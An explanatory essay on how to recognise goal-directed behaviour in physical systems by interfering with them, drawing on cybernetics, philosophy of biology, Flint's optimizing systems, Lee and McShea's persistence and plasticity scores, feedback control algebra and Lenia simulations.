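# Identifying goal-directed behaviour in physical systems by how they respond to interference

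## What it means to ask whether a physical system seeks something

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends towards a particular result and, when something gets in the way, changes so that it still brings about that result. For example, a falcon alters its flight when its prey turns, and a homing torpedo moves its rudder when the target ship changes course. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what such things have in common, and some hold that only a mind can have a goal. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, instead look for goal-directedness from outside, by interfering with a process and recording what happens next. Interference here means any change from outside to a system or its surroundings while the process is running. Control theorists call it a disturbance.

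A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked how anyone can pick out the "bubbles of seekingness" in the universe, the parts that respond to changes elsewhere with motions that make up for them. In this sense, a cell wants something if blocking the process by which it gets that thing makes it move in ways that compensate. The commenter also asked what it shows if the response differs with the size of the interference, and whether an observer could identify conflict between two such bubbles. A bubble of this kind can be called a goal-directed subsystem, meaning a part of the world whose activity changes to cancel, wholly or partly, the effect of interference with some outcome.

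The comment was posted under *There are no coherence theorems*, in which EJT attacked an argument that people working on AI safety had discussed for about fifteen years. According to that argument, theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (roughly, ones that another available strategy beats) unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. EJT denies that any such theorems exist. Both sides take for granted that they are discussing an agent, whereas the commenter asked which pieces of matter have preferences at all and how one would find out.

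### Fixed paths and fixed ends

The American psychologist William James described the basic experiment in 1890. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card for as long as it stays there and never move around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings follow a fixed path, which reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to block it, while Romeo varies his path to reach a fixed end.

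James's second pair of cases makes a better experiment because the surroundings are the same for both. Air bubbles rise through water until they meet an inverted jar, and they stay there. A frog that needs air also swims straight up and meets the jar, but it then searches about, swims back down and gets out under the rim. Without the jar, both would have gone straight to the surface, and an observer who only watched would have had no basis for telling them apart.

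James took the choice of means to a fixed end as the mark of mind, but his own physiological examples make that inference look doubtful. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is cut off, the stump moves uselessly; then, in many frogs, there is a pause, and the left foot wipes the acid off instead. Pflüger and Lewes, two physiological writers James discussed, argued that a mere trigger could not do this, since pulling one trigger of a shotgun never fires the other barrel. They inferred a purpose in the spinal cord. Others judged the same well-adapted reflexes unconscious and concluded that consciousness adds nothing even to voluntary acts. James conceded that an outside observer might be wholly unable to tell automatic acts from willed ones.

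The frog experiment shows only that some arrangement in the cord and limbs replaces one movement with another when the first fails to remove the acid. This holds whether or not the frog feels anything. A built-in sequence (same side first, other side if the irritation continues) would be enough to produce the behaviour. The experiment also widens the range of useful interference, because amputation changes the system itself, whereas the jar changes its surroundings, and a system can compensate for either. Since some frogs only move the stump, a single trial on one animal proves little.

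### One heated room

A heated room is a simple example that shows all the concepts a more exact test needs. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. A thermostat switches the room's 2,000-watt heater on when the room temperature falls to 19.5 °C and off when it rises to 20.5 °C.

The state of the room is what one must know to predict what it will do next, which here is the temperature and whether the heater is on. A trajectory is the sequence of states the room passes through. Starting from 10 °C, the room warms to 20.5 °C and then drifts up and down within the one-degree band. That band is the target set, the small set of states towards which the system tends to move. The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the room ends up in the band. A room at 10 °C is in the basin, and so is a room at 26 °C, although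 the hot room returns to the band just by losing heat through its walls while the heater stays off. A room whose heater has burnt out is outside the basin.

Paths and distances can describe changes in a variable such as temperature as well as movement in physical space. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe a house with thermostat-controlled heating and cooling as moving through a space of temperatures, much as a bacterium moves through a dish towards food.

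A change in the weather can serve as the interference. When the air outside cools from 5 °C to 2 °C, holding the room at 20 °C takes 1,800 watts instead of 1,500. The heater had been running 75 per cent of the time; it now runs 90 per cent of the time, and the room stays in its band. Recognising the extra heating as compensation requires a comparison with a plain heater that gives out 1,500 watts whatever happens. With the plain heater, the same room is also at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, but when the air outside cools by three degrees, the room does too.

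Compensation can also fall short. With the air outside back at 5 °C, someone opens a window, and the room now loses 200 watts per degree. The thermostat keeps the heater on constantly, but the room still cools to 15 °C. With the plain heater it would have cooled to 12.5 °C, so the thermostat has prevented a third of the drop.

Negative feedback produces this behaviour. The temperature affects the thermostat, which controls the heater, which changes the temperature in the direction that reduces the error. The error is the temperature's distance from the reference value, the value the system keeps it near, in this case 20 °C. The reference value is easy to confuse with the target set because the two coincide in good conditions. They differ when the window is open. The thermostat's setting has not changed, but the room settles five degrees below it, so an observer who inferred the goal from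 the room's final temperature would get the goal wrong.

### From feedback to persistence and plasticity

Engineers had used such loops for centuries before anyone used them to explain what a goal is. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces that step to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's failed wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The work led Wiener to think of purpose as action that narrows the gap between the current state and a goal.

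Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned the idea into a classification. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if all the energy comes from the immediate push, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and used examples to clarify it. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition. A gun also serves a purpose, but it can be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because the goal is part of how the machine works, not just something its users have in mind.

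Their criterion for the most important class of purposeful behaviour was more precise. The difference between the object's present state and the goal must control what the object does. They called this behaviour teleological, a word that had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. Negative feedback requires no such cause, since the torpedo responds to the sound reaching it now.

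A loop of this sort does not guarantee success. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots, then overshoots again with each correction, in growing swings, until it misses. They compared it to a patient with cerebellar disease whose hand, carrying a glass of water to the mouth, shakes more and more widely until the water spills. Some purposeful behaviour also shows no feedback while it is under way. They classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although it is too quick for any signal from the frog to correct it. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. It also means that an experimenter's timing matters. If the frog were moved in mid-strike, the snake would no more adjust its course than a falling stone would, but it might adjust if the frog were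 moved a second earlier.

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a further difficulty, which Lee and McShea call the problem of the missing goal-object. People have searched for the Holy Grail, which sends out no signals to guide them. The heated room suggests part of an answer. Its thermostat compares the temperature with a stored setting, so there can be an error to correct even if the room has never been at 20 °C.

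Others identified goal-directedness by the variety of means a system can use to reach an end. In 1945 the biologist E. S. Russell listed rules for what he called directive activity. One rule, as given in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". Another is that where several methods normally work together, more of one can make up for a shortage of another. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) required that a system modify its behaviour with respect to its target so as to attain it. R. B. Braithwaite (1953) took the distinguishing feature to be plasticity, meaning movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances.

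Ernest Nagel, in the 1960s and 1970s, combined plasticity with persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines both. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. Tugby counts as a disturbance only what would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated. The definition of persistence therefore includes the comparison with the plain heater, and its limit to a certain range of disturbances allows for the open window.

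*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) recounts Nagel's standard example of goal-directed behaviour, the water content of human blood, which the body holds near 90 per cent. But Nagel did not think the pattern of behaviour was enough. The system's parts also had to be organised so that when a deviation changes some of them, others change in a way that corrects it. He therefore excluded a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

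Lee and McShea present the 1943 paper as an early attempt to define goals by internal mechanism, while Tugby groups it with Braithwaite as an analysis of behaviour patterns. The paper supports both readings because it first describes a method that leaves internal structure aside and then defines teleology by a feedback mechanism.

Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed about what makes a process goal-directed. Mayr held that an evolved programme, chiefly a genetic one, makes a process goal-directed by guiding it, and that feedback only improves its precision. Nagel replied that nobody can observe the programme, so judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha seems right that this reply is weak, because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Interfering with a system can help people tell whether a process is goal-directed, but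 Mayr could accept every result and still say that the programme is what makes it so. Okasha also doubts that goal-directedness is an objective kind of thing in nature, partly because "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology. An experimenter can avoid some of that doubt by naming the outcome and the interference each time, and claiming only that this system compensates for this interference with this outcome.

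### Returning, seeking and preferring

Saying that a system wants a state is a stronger claim than saying that it returns to that state. There are three claims to distinguish here, each stronger than the last, and people often treat evidence for a weaker claim as if it supported a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that a system returns to a state after a disturbance, which describes only the system's trajectory. In the room with the plain 1,500-watt heater, the temperature climbs back to 20 °C after a blast of cold air comes in and the door is shut, although nothing in the room has changed its activity in response.

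A system seeks a state if its activity changes to offset whatever would otherwise keep it away from that state. The thermostat passes this test, but the plain heater fails it as soon as the weather turns permanently colder. A system may seek a state from one direction and merely return to it from another, as the thermostat room does when it compensates for being too cold but not for being too hot. A claim that a system seeks a state must therefore specify a direction and a range. Seeking is also a matter of degree, and Lee and McShea argue that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, so a system may have much of one and little of the other.

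A system can seek something without getting it. Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The crouch is consistent with the cat being after a mouse, but also with its being after a bird. The natural way to tell these apart is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse or a bird appeared. Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions of seeking in terms of what a system would do either meet counterexamples or become empty. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce goals to patterns of behaviour. It is less serious for an experimenter, who needs evidence about a particular cat more than a definition that covers every possible cat. The experimenter can release a mouse on one occasion and a bird on another and see which the cat pursues.

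The LessWrong thread treated preference as the key question. A claim about preference concerns at least two states, and nothing said so far about the thermostat supports such a claim. It responds with full heat at both 15 °C and 18 °C, and with the window open the room ends at 15 °C because no warmer state is within reach. Testing for a preference requires making two outcomes available to the same system and seeing which it brings about. For example, an experimenter can offer a rat two foods, one on each side. If the rat goes left, the experimenter swaps the foods, since the rat may simply tend to turn left. If it now goes right, the experimenter puts a barrier in front of the food it has been choosing, to see whether it climbs over or settles for the other. Even then the answer may not last, because a rat that has eaten its fill of one food takes no more of it until the need returns. A stable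 choice between two foods is also far less than expected utility theory requires of an agent, which is a consistent ranking of all its options, including gambles.

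## Measuring return to a goal after interference

The claim that a system returns to a state is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can push the system off course and track what it does. To measure the return, the experimenter has to decide beforehand which states count as a return, what kind of push to use, and how much apparent return to expect by chance.

### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and that keeps tending towards the same target set if something perturbs it on the way. The system has to be closed, containing both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. For example, a sealed chamber might hold builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone gets in and knocks down a few walls, the builders put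 them up again, and the chamber still ends up with a house that matches the blueprint. Since food and power run out eventually, Flint suggests a time limit as one refinement.

Many systems settle into a state or stay in one without meeting this definition. Rolling billiard balls eventually stop, but if someone moves one while they are still rolling, they stop somewhere else. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but nothing brings back a molecule that has escaped, so the cap only preserves a state the water was already in. Flint is less consistent later, when he gives an orbiting satellite as an example of a limit cycle. A limit cycle is a repeating loop, and it attracts a system only if nearby paths close in on it. The nudged satellite's path doesn't close in on its original orbit.

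Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many dimensions a system can be perturbed along, and how far along each, without changing where it tends to go. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone turns it into a cube. If a robot makes sure the ball gets to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over. He concludes that optimization is a matter of degree and places the ball without the robot at the weak end.

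The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, since a single wrong bit in its memory could disable it. This is typical of systems with high duality, in which an observer can tell the part that optimizes (the robot) from the part it optimizes (the ball). Such systems often tolerate interference with the optimized part much better than interference with the optimizer. A tree has low duality because no single part of it makes the rest grow. It grows towards its full size after losing leaves or branches, and can even sprout again from the base after someone cuts through the trunk.

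Retargetability is the extent to which a microscopic change can give the system a new target set while leaving it just as robust. Flipping a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley. No such change would make the lone ball roll anywhere else. The tree is less retargetable than the robot but more so than the ball, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

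None of these measures can be expressed as a number yet. Robustness comes closest, but the number of dimensions depends on how the observer describes the system. One commenter pointed out that adding dummy variables that always reset to zero makes the basin arbitrarily large without enlarging the target set. Estimates of the basin's volume have the same problem. Naming the dimensions is safer than counting them. For example, the room with the thermostat is robust to changes in the outside temperature down to about 0 °C, where its heater has to run all the time, whereas the room with the plain heater is robust only to brief chills.

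### A program that finds the square root of two

Flint's most exact example is a short computer program. It starts from a guess, x, and improves it by gradient descent, which means taking repeated steps downhill on some function. The function here is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts the slope times a fixed step size:

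new x = x − step size × 4x(x² − 2)

The program starts with a step size of 0.05 and a first guess of 1.0. The slope at 1.0 is −4, so the program adds 0.2 and gets 1.2. At 1.2 the slope is about −2.7, which takes the estimate to 1.334, and the next step takes it to 1.393. The true value is 1.414.

If someone overwrites the 1.393 with 1.8 while the program is running, the next step lowers the estimate by 0.446, to 1.354, because the slope at 1.8 is about 8.9. That overshoots slightly, and the estimate then climbs through 1.399 and 1.411 to 1.414. The interference adds about two steps. This program is unusual, because most would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable halfway through.

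But it is less robust than Flint claims, because it goes wrong for some of the starting states he includes. These states have the estimate set to "each representable floating point number", meaning any number the computer can store.

| Someone overwrites the estimate with | Next estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.354, 1.399, 1.411 | settles at 1.414 |
| −1 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | settles at −1.414 |
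| 0 | 0 | stops at once, because the slope is zero |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | settles at −1.414 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −53,750 | grows without limit |

Whether −1 counts as a failure depends on the target set. The negative root also squares to 2, and the function has a second minimum there. If the target set contains both roots, the program has reached it, but the answer is still wrong for anyone who wanted the positive root.

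The value 4 lies outside the basin whichever root is taken as the goal. With this step size, each step multiplies the estimate by 1.4 − 0.2x². Once x² is more than 12, the multiplier is below −1, so the estimate changes sign and moves further from zero at every step. The basin therefore ends at the square root of 12, about 3.46 on either side of zero. Estimates inside that limit can reach either root, and the sign of the starting estimate doesn't determine which. An estimate of 2 leads to the positive root and 3 to the negative one, but −3 leads to the positive one. An experimenter who tried only one large push in each direction would misjudge this basin.

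Flint's own code uses a smaller step size, 0.001. His claim fails there too, because the estimate escapes from anywhere beyond about 22.4. The smaller step widens the basin but slows the return. Close to the root, a step of 0.05 removes about 80 per cent of the remaining error, while a step of 0.001 removes 1.6 per cent. A report of an experiment should therefore give both how far the system can be pushed and still return, and how quickly it returns.

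The target set also needs a stated width. Flint says that the disturbed and undisturbed runs will agree bit for bit if the program has time to converge to the limit of the machine's precision. But his code stops when the slope falls below a hundred-millionth, at which point two runs might still differ by about a billionth. That difference doesn't matter here, but for a room or an animal, the width can decide whether the system counts as having returned.

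### Scoring the path

The arrival of a system in its target set says little about how it got there. Lee and McShea score the path itself, with one number for persistence and another for plasticity. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the thing closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so if it moved at random. Suppose that a bacterium can move only left or right, so that R is 0.5, and that 52 of its 100 moves go towards the goal. Then P is (0.52 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.04. Something that headed for the goal on 4 moves and wandered on the other 96, getting 48 of those right by luck, would have the same score. A score of 1 means that every move is a good one, and a score of 0 means no better than chance.

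R depends on the surroundings. At a point on a grid where only one of the four possible moves leads closer to the goal, R is 0.25, and if 52 of 100 moves lead closer, P is 0.36. In a corner where every possible move leads closer, R is 1 and the formula is undefined, because even random moves would always lead closer.

Persistence can be measured this way without interfering with the system. Lee and McShea reason that a perturbation leaves the system at some location, and the measure depends on which way the system tends to move from there, so any location can be used. This makes it easy to use old recordings, but it also means the score alone doesn't compare what happened with an interference to what would have happened without it.

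One measure of plasticity compares the system with one that goes straight to its goal. S is the slope of a line fitted to path length against starting distance from the goal, and plasticity is Q = 1/S. If the system always takes the shortest route, each extra unit of starting distance adds one unit to the path, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra unit adds two, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a plate

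Lee and McShea first applied the scores to another team's recordings of *E. coli*. The bacteria swam in a channel between a reservoir containing an attractive chemical and one without it. A bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles into a random new direction. Its straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising, but it adapts to a steady concentration. The researchers kept tracks that lasted at least two seconds, noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second, and counted a move as good if it led up the gradient. They divided the channel into bands so that conditions within each would be roughly the same.

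In nine of the eleven bands, P was between 0.03 and 0.05. It was about zero in the band with the highest concentration and 0.16 in the one with the lowest, and the researchers attributed both exceptions to tracks lost at the ends of the recorded area. Each of the nine bands had about 24,000 to 28,000 moves. With only a hundred moves, a score of 0.04 could easily be chance, since a fair coin tossed a hundred times gives 52 or more heads about two fifths of the time. Successive half-seconds of one bacterium's swimming are probably not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from the same number of independent moves. The scores were still positive in all nine bands on each of the three days of recording, so the bias looks real, though tiny.

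The target of the bias is less clear. *E. coli* cannot metabolise the attractant, so the bacteria were moving towards a place with no extra food. The score would be the same whether one called the goal food or a high concentration of this chemical.

The plasticity scores are harder to trust. Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and measured the paths of the bacteria that reached it. The slope was 1.40 with the line at one position, giving a Q of 0.71, and 1.99 with the line further up the gradient, giving a Q of 0.50. Both scores are surprisingly high for bacteria that swim the right way only 52 times in 100. If all moves were the same length, such a bacterium would get 4 units closer to the line for every 100 it swam, so its path would on average be 25 times as long as its progress toward the line. Part of the explanation must be that the analysis left out bacteria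 that had not reached the line when their tracks ended, and these have the longest paths. The researchers acknowledge the missing tracks but see no reason for them to bias the slope. A bias seems more likely, because a bacterium that starts far from the line gets into the data only if it swims fairly directly.

The second demonstration used a heat source hidden under a metal plate marked with a 17-by-9 grid. One person, who didn't know where the source was, started at the centre and moved a finger along the grid lines until it reached the source. The person did this 40 times with the source in different places, and reported first feeling the warmth an average of 3.9 grid units (about 10 centimetres) away.

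Between one and four units from the source, P was between 0.39 and 0.48. From four to twelve units it fell to between 0.09 and 0.26, still above zero even though the person usually couldn't feel any heat that far away. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn back towards unexplored parts, which the calculation of R did not allow for. So a searcher can get a positive score for persistence towards a goal it has not yet detected. Trials with no heat source would have shown how much of the score came from this habit. Beyond twelve units the scores varied between −0.24 and 1, but no band there had more than 11 moves.

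The person's plasticity was only 0.18, partly because much of each path was blind searching. Measuring the starting distance in a straight line also lowered the score, because the finger had to follow the grid. For example, a source three squares across and four up is five units away but takes seven steps to reach.

The person scored higher than the bacteria on persistence and lower on plasticity, which Lee and McShea take as evidence that the two are partly independent. They also warn against reading much into differences between the species, because the conditions were so different, and this weakens the evidence for independence too. Their thought experiment supports the claim better. One person zigzags, nearly always getting slightly closer to the goal, while another mostly wanders in tiny steps but occasionally makes a long dash straight for it. The first has high persistence and low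 plasticity, and the second has the reverse, because the persistence score counts moves regardless of length.

Neither score can show that something is goal-directed, as Lee and McShea acknowledge. They set no cut-off and offer the metrics for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. This restriction is necessary because a marble sliding down the side of a bowl of syrup would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, much higher than the person and the bacteria, since every move takes it closer to the bottom by the shortest route. One also has to know where the goal is before counting any moves as good. The metrics are better suited to comparing one kind of system under different conditions, such as the same bacteria in a steeper gradient.

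### Goals as attractors

In dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time, an attractor is a target set with a basin around it. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) identifies goals with far-from-equilibrium attractors. He argues that this explains plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and the other signs of goal-directedness that earlier writers listed. A system is far from equilibrium if it stays as it is only while energy or matter keeps flowing through it, as a candle flame does. On this account, a perturbation is "automatically compensated" as long as it leaves the system in the same basin.

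Heylighen also proposes how such goals originated. Self-maintaining sets of reactions tend to form in a complex network of chemical reactions, where the products of some reactions are used in others. He regards these sets as an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems, and so of the beginning of life.

The energy condition excludes the ball in the bowl, which settles at the bottom and needs nothing supplied to stay there. It doesn't exclude the room with the plain heater, which is far from equilibrium in cold weather because it would cool if the heater stopped. Heylighen's "compensated" covers any return to the attractor, even if no activity changes to cause it. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, come closer to the missing condition. They contrast goal-directedness with a leaf that goes wherever the wind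 blows it, and describe systems whose output feeds back into their input, which is true of the thermostat but not the plain heater.

The energy condition may also exclude too much. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that it rules out patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation with no obvious equivalent of energy. Lenia is a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1, and the same rule updates every cell according to the cells around it. Under some rules, a patch of active cells keeps its shape as it moves across the grid. They would drop the condition and place everything from the ball in the bowl to a human being on one scale of attractor complexity, though they admit that nobody yet knows whether this would give a usable measure.

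Cool and colleagues had to define a target set for patterns that never stay exactly the same, a problem that the square-root program avoids. For each of four travelling patterns, they took 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed movement and worked out a typical form, ignoring position and direction. The snapshot least like the typical form set the limit of normal variation. After an interference, they counted a pattern as recovered if its average difference from the typical form over five successive frames was within that limit. They counted it as dead if almost no activity remained, and as not recovered if anything else happened, such as uncontrolled growth or a change into another pattern.

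They then hid a block of nine cells from the updating rule, testing every active position in each pattern in turn. In one pattern, the block killed the pattern at most positions along the front, while in another it was never fatal but sometimes led to uncontrolled growth or a different pattern. The positions where the block turned a pattern sharply off course were next to those where it killed the pattern or kept it from recovering. Patterns that recovered after a sharp turn took longer to do so and became more distorted in the process, which suggests they had come close to the edge of the basin.

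These patterns recover their form but not their direction of travel. An observer who tracked only direction would conclude that they don't return, so anyone claiming that a pattern returns must specify which variable returns. One kind of interference also reaches only part of a basin, so a pattern that survives every hidden block might not survive some other change to its cells.

Many goals are temporary, such as a rat's goal of eating one food until it has had enough, so an attractor that lasts as long as the system does is a poor model of them. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, treats goals as transient attractors in an organism's activity, which serve as means to further ends and ultimately to keeping the organism going.

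### Whether an attractor is an agent

A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* made two objections. The first is that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition, because a system that is still inside the basin after a perturbation will, by the definition of a basin, reach the target set. Flint's concept is therefore just the familiar one of an attractor, as Flint comes close to saying in the post.

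This is clearly right for the square-root program. Once someone has typed in 1.8, the program does exactly what it would have done if it had started at 1.8. Replacing the 2 in the formula with a 3 also changes the state, because the formula is in the computer's memory and so is part of the state of a closed system. This change moves the system out of the basin, and the program then converges to 1.732 from the same estimate.

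Experimenters, however, rarely know the whole state. They record a few variables, and starting a system from many values of those variables doesn't show how it responds to interference with everything else. An experimenter who varied only the starting temperature of the two heated rooms, for instance, might never find out that one has a thermostat. The clause may be mathematically redundant, but the list of perturbations a system withstands is the most informative part of the result.

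The reviewer's second objection is that an attractor is not yet an agent, because agency requires learning as well as optimization. An agent can steer towards an outcome in a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition without learning includes bacteria spreading an infection and runaway global warming. The reviewer, who was thinking about risks from AI, argued that these call for quite different remedies. Flint does distinguish optimizing systems from goal-directed agents, and counts a tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, though he doesn't explain the difference. Replying to a different commenter, he accepted that a galaxy with a large black hole at its centre would be an optimizing system, and said his definition was therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

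The reviewer added that a target set is all or nothing, whereas agents usually care about better and worse. Even with the thermostat, a test that checks only whether the room returned to its temperature band would record the open window as a failure and miss the partial compensation.

The point about learning seems right as a claim about agents, but a system can compensate without learning. A thermostat responds to its thousandth cold night just as it did to its first. To test whether a system learns, an experimenter can repeat the same interference and see whether the return gets quicker or more direct. Lee and McShea's scores rely on the mechanism staying the same throughout, so early and late trials would need separate scores. Pooling all 40 searches of the metal plate, as Lee and McShea did, would hide any improvement.

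## What produces compensation, and how it differs from a restoring force

Feedback can cancel most of an interference, and a little algebra predicts how much will remain. Suppose the heated room has a heater whose power varies smoothly instead of switching on and off. Let v be the room temperature and d the temperature outside. Let o be the number of degrees by which the heater warms the room above the outside air, which is its power in watts divided by 100. Then

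v = o + d

The controller sets the heater's output in proportion to the error, which is the reference value r minus v:

o = G(r − v)

The constant G is the loop gain, or how strongly the loop acts against each degree of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives v = G(r − v) + d, and solving for v gives

v = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

A change in d therefore changes v by only 1/(1 + G) times as much. If G is 50 and the air outside warms by 10 degrees, from 5 °C to 15 °C, the room warms by 10/51, or about 0.2, of a degree. The heater offsets the rest by cutting its power from about 1,470 watts to 490. With the plain heater, the room would have warmed by 10 degrees.

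The room never quite reaches the reference value, because this heater gives out heat only when there is an error. With the controller set to 20 °C and 5 °C outside, the room settles at 19.7 °C. A higher gain reduces the error, but it can also cause growing swings like those Rosenblueth and colleagues described if the heater or thermometer is slow to respond. The formula applies only if the loop settles and the heater can supply the power the equation requires.

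### Adding up the error

Integral control gets rid of the remaining error. The controller adds up the error over time and sets its output from the running total, so the output keeps changing as long as there is any error:

rate of change of o = k(r − v)

The constant k sets how quickly the output responds. If e stands for the error, r − v, the two equations together give

rate of change of e = −ke − (rate of change of d)

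If the air outside suddenly warms by 10 degrees and stays at its new temperature, the last term is zero after the jump and the error shrinks exponentially. With k at 2 per hour, 1.4 degrees of error remain after one hour and 0.2 after two, ignoring the time the room takes to warm or cool. The heater keeps the right output even when the error has gone to zero, because the running total remains. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) describes this total as a memory variable.

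If the air outside warms at a steady rate, a, the error settles at a size of a/k. At one degree per hour, the room stays half a degree too warm until the outside air stops warming. Integral control therefore cancels a constant interference completely but leaves a fixed error when the interference grows steadily.

### Springs with the same equations

A small error might seem to be evidence of a controller, but springs can produce the same one. Imagine a block on a smooth table, attached to a stiff spring on one side and a weak spring on the other. The far end of the stiff spring is fixed, and an experimenter can move the far end of the weak one. The block comes to rest where the two forces balance:

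K(r − v) = c(v − d)

where K is the stiffness of the stiff spring and c that of the weak one. Dividing by c and writing G for K/c gives v = G(r − v) + d, which is the equation for the heated room.

| Symbol | Heated room | Block on two springs |
|---|---|---|
| v | room temperature | position of the block |
| r | controller's setting | block position at which the stiff spring is relaxed |
| d | temperature outside | block position at which the weak spring is relaxed |
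| G | loop gain | stiffness of the stiff spring divided by that of the weak one |

If one spring is 50 times as stiff as the other, moving the end of the weak spring by 10 centimetres moves the block by 0.2 centimetres.

A complete return is no better as evidence. An experimenter could replace the weak spring with a damper, such as a piston in oil, which resists movement in proportion to its speed. If the experimenter quickly moves the damper's far end by 10 centimetres and holds it there, the block moves with it and then creeps all the way back. If the far end keeps moving at a steady speed a, the block stays a distance a/k from its resting place, where k is the spring's stiffness divided by the damper's resistance. The integral controller gives the same results, so recordings of r, d and v alone couldn't show which system produced them.

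Many other passive systems oppose change. A ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back because gravity pulls it down the slope. By Le Chatelier's principle, a mixture in chemical equilibrium shifts in a direction that partly offsets a change in its conditions. For example, molecules of nitrogen dioxide gas join in pairs and split apart. If the volume of such a mixture is halved at room temperature and one atmosphere, more molecules pair up, and the pressure rises to about 1.9 atmospheres instead of 2. But the mixture has no reference pressure. Once it has settled, it opposes a move back to one atmosphere as much as a move further away.

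Lenz's law is the equivalent for magnetism. A change in the magnetic field through a metal loop drives a current in the loop, and the current's own field opposes the change. This effect slows a magnet falling down a copper pipe but doesn't bring it back up. In a superconducting ring, which has no electrical resistance, the current can cancel the change completely and keep doing so. The ring's activity changes in a way that offsets the interference, so a change of this kind is not enough to show that a system seeks anything.

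In all these cases the interference supplies the energy for the response. Whoever lifts the ball, squeezes the gas or brings the magnet up to the ring has to push against the opposing force. The weather, by contrast, doesn't power the heater. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* makes a similar distinction between a stable system, which returns to equilibrium without effort, and a goal-directed one, which has to act to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

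### Barriers and detours

Putting a barrier in the way distinguishes Flint's lone ball, which stops, from the ball whose robot lifts it over. Putting a wall between Romeo and Juliet is the same test. But some passive systems also pass it. Water running downhill fills the hollow behind a dam and then spills over the top or round the side. A gas leaking into an empty container gets through a maze because its molecules move in every direction.

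The thermostat, by contrast, cannot get around a barrier. If someone seals the heater inside an insulated cupboard, the thermostat leaves it on at full power while the room gets colder, because it has no other way to warm the room. A barrier therefore tests whether a system has more than one way to reach its goal. The thermostat has only one, though it can still compensate for changes in the weather.

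Turning away from an obstacle is weaker evidence of goal-directed behaviour than getting round it. Cool and colleagues hid small blocks inside their Lenia patterns and also hid larger regions of the grid in the patterns' path. For the larger regions, they used ten layouts and started each pattern in 360 different directions. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the hidden regions or skirt their edges, sometimes before any of their own active cells had reached them. The fourth usually died. The rules weren't designed to produce avoidance, and the researchers attribute it to the same dynamics that restore a pattern's shape. The patterns don't recover their direction of travel, so they showed no sign of heading for a place on the other side.

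### False readings, power cuts and new settings

Another test is to cut off the information a system might be using. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea describe dung beetles, which use polarised light from the sky to walk away from a dung pile in a straight line, over stones and through bushes. When researchers fitted the beetles with head shields that blocked their view of the sky, they could no longer find their way from the pile, although the shields did not affect their legs. A compass needle also loses its direction in an iron box, but the box removes the force that turns the needle, whereas the shields blocked light that guided the beetles without pushing them.

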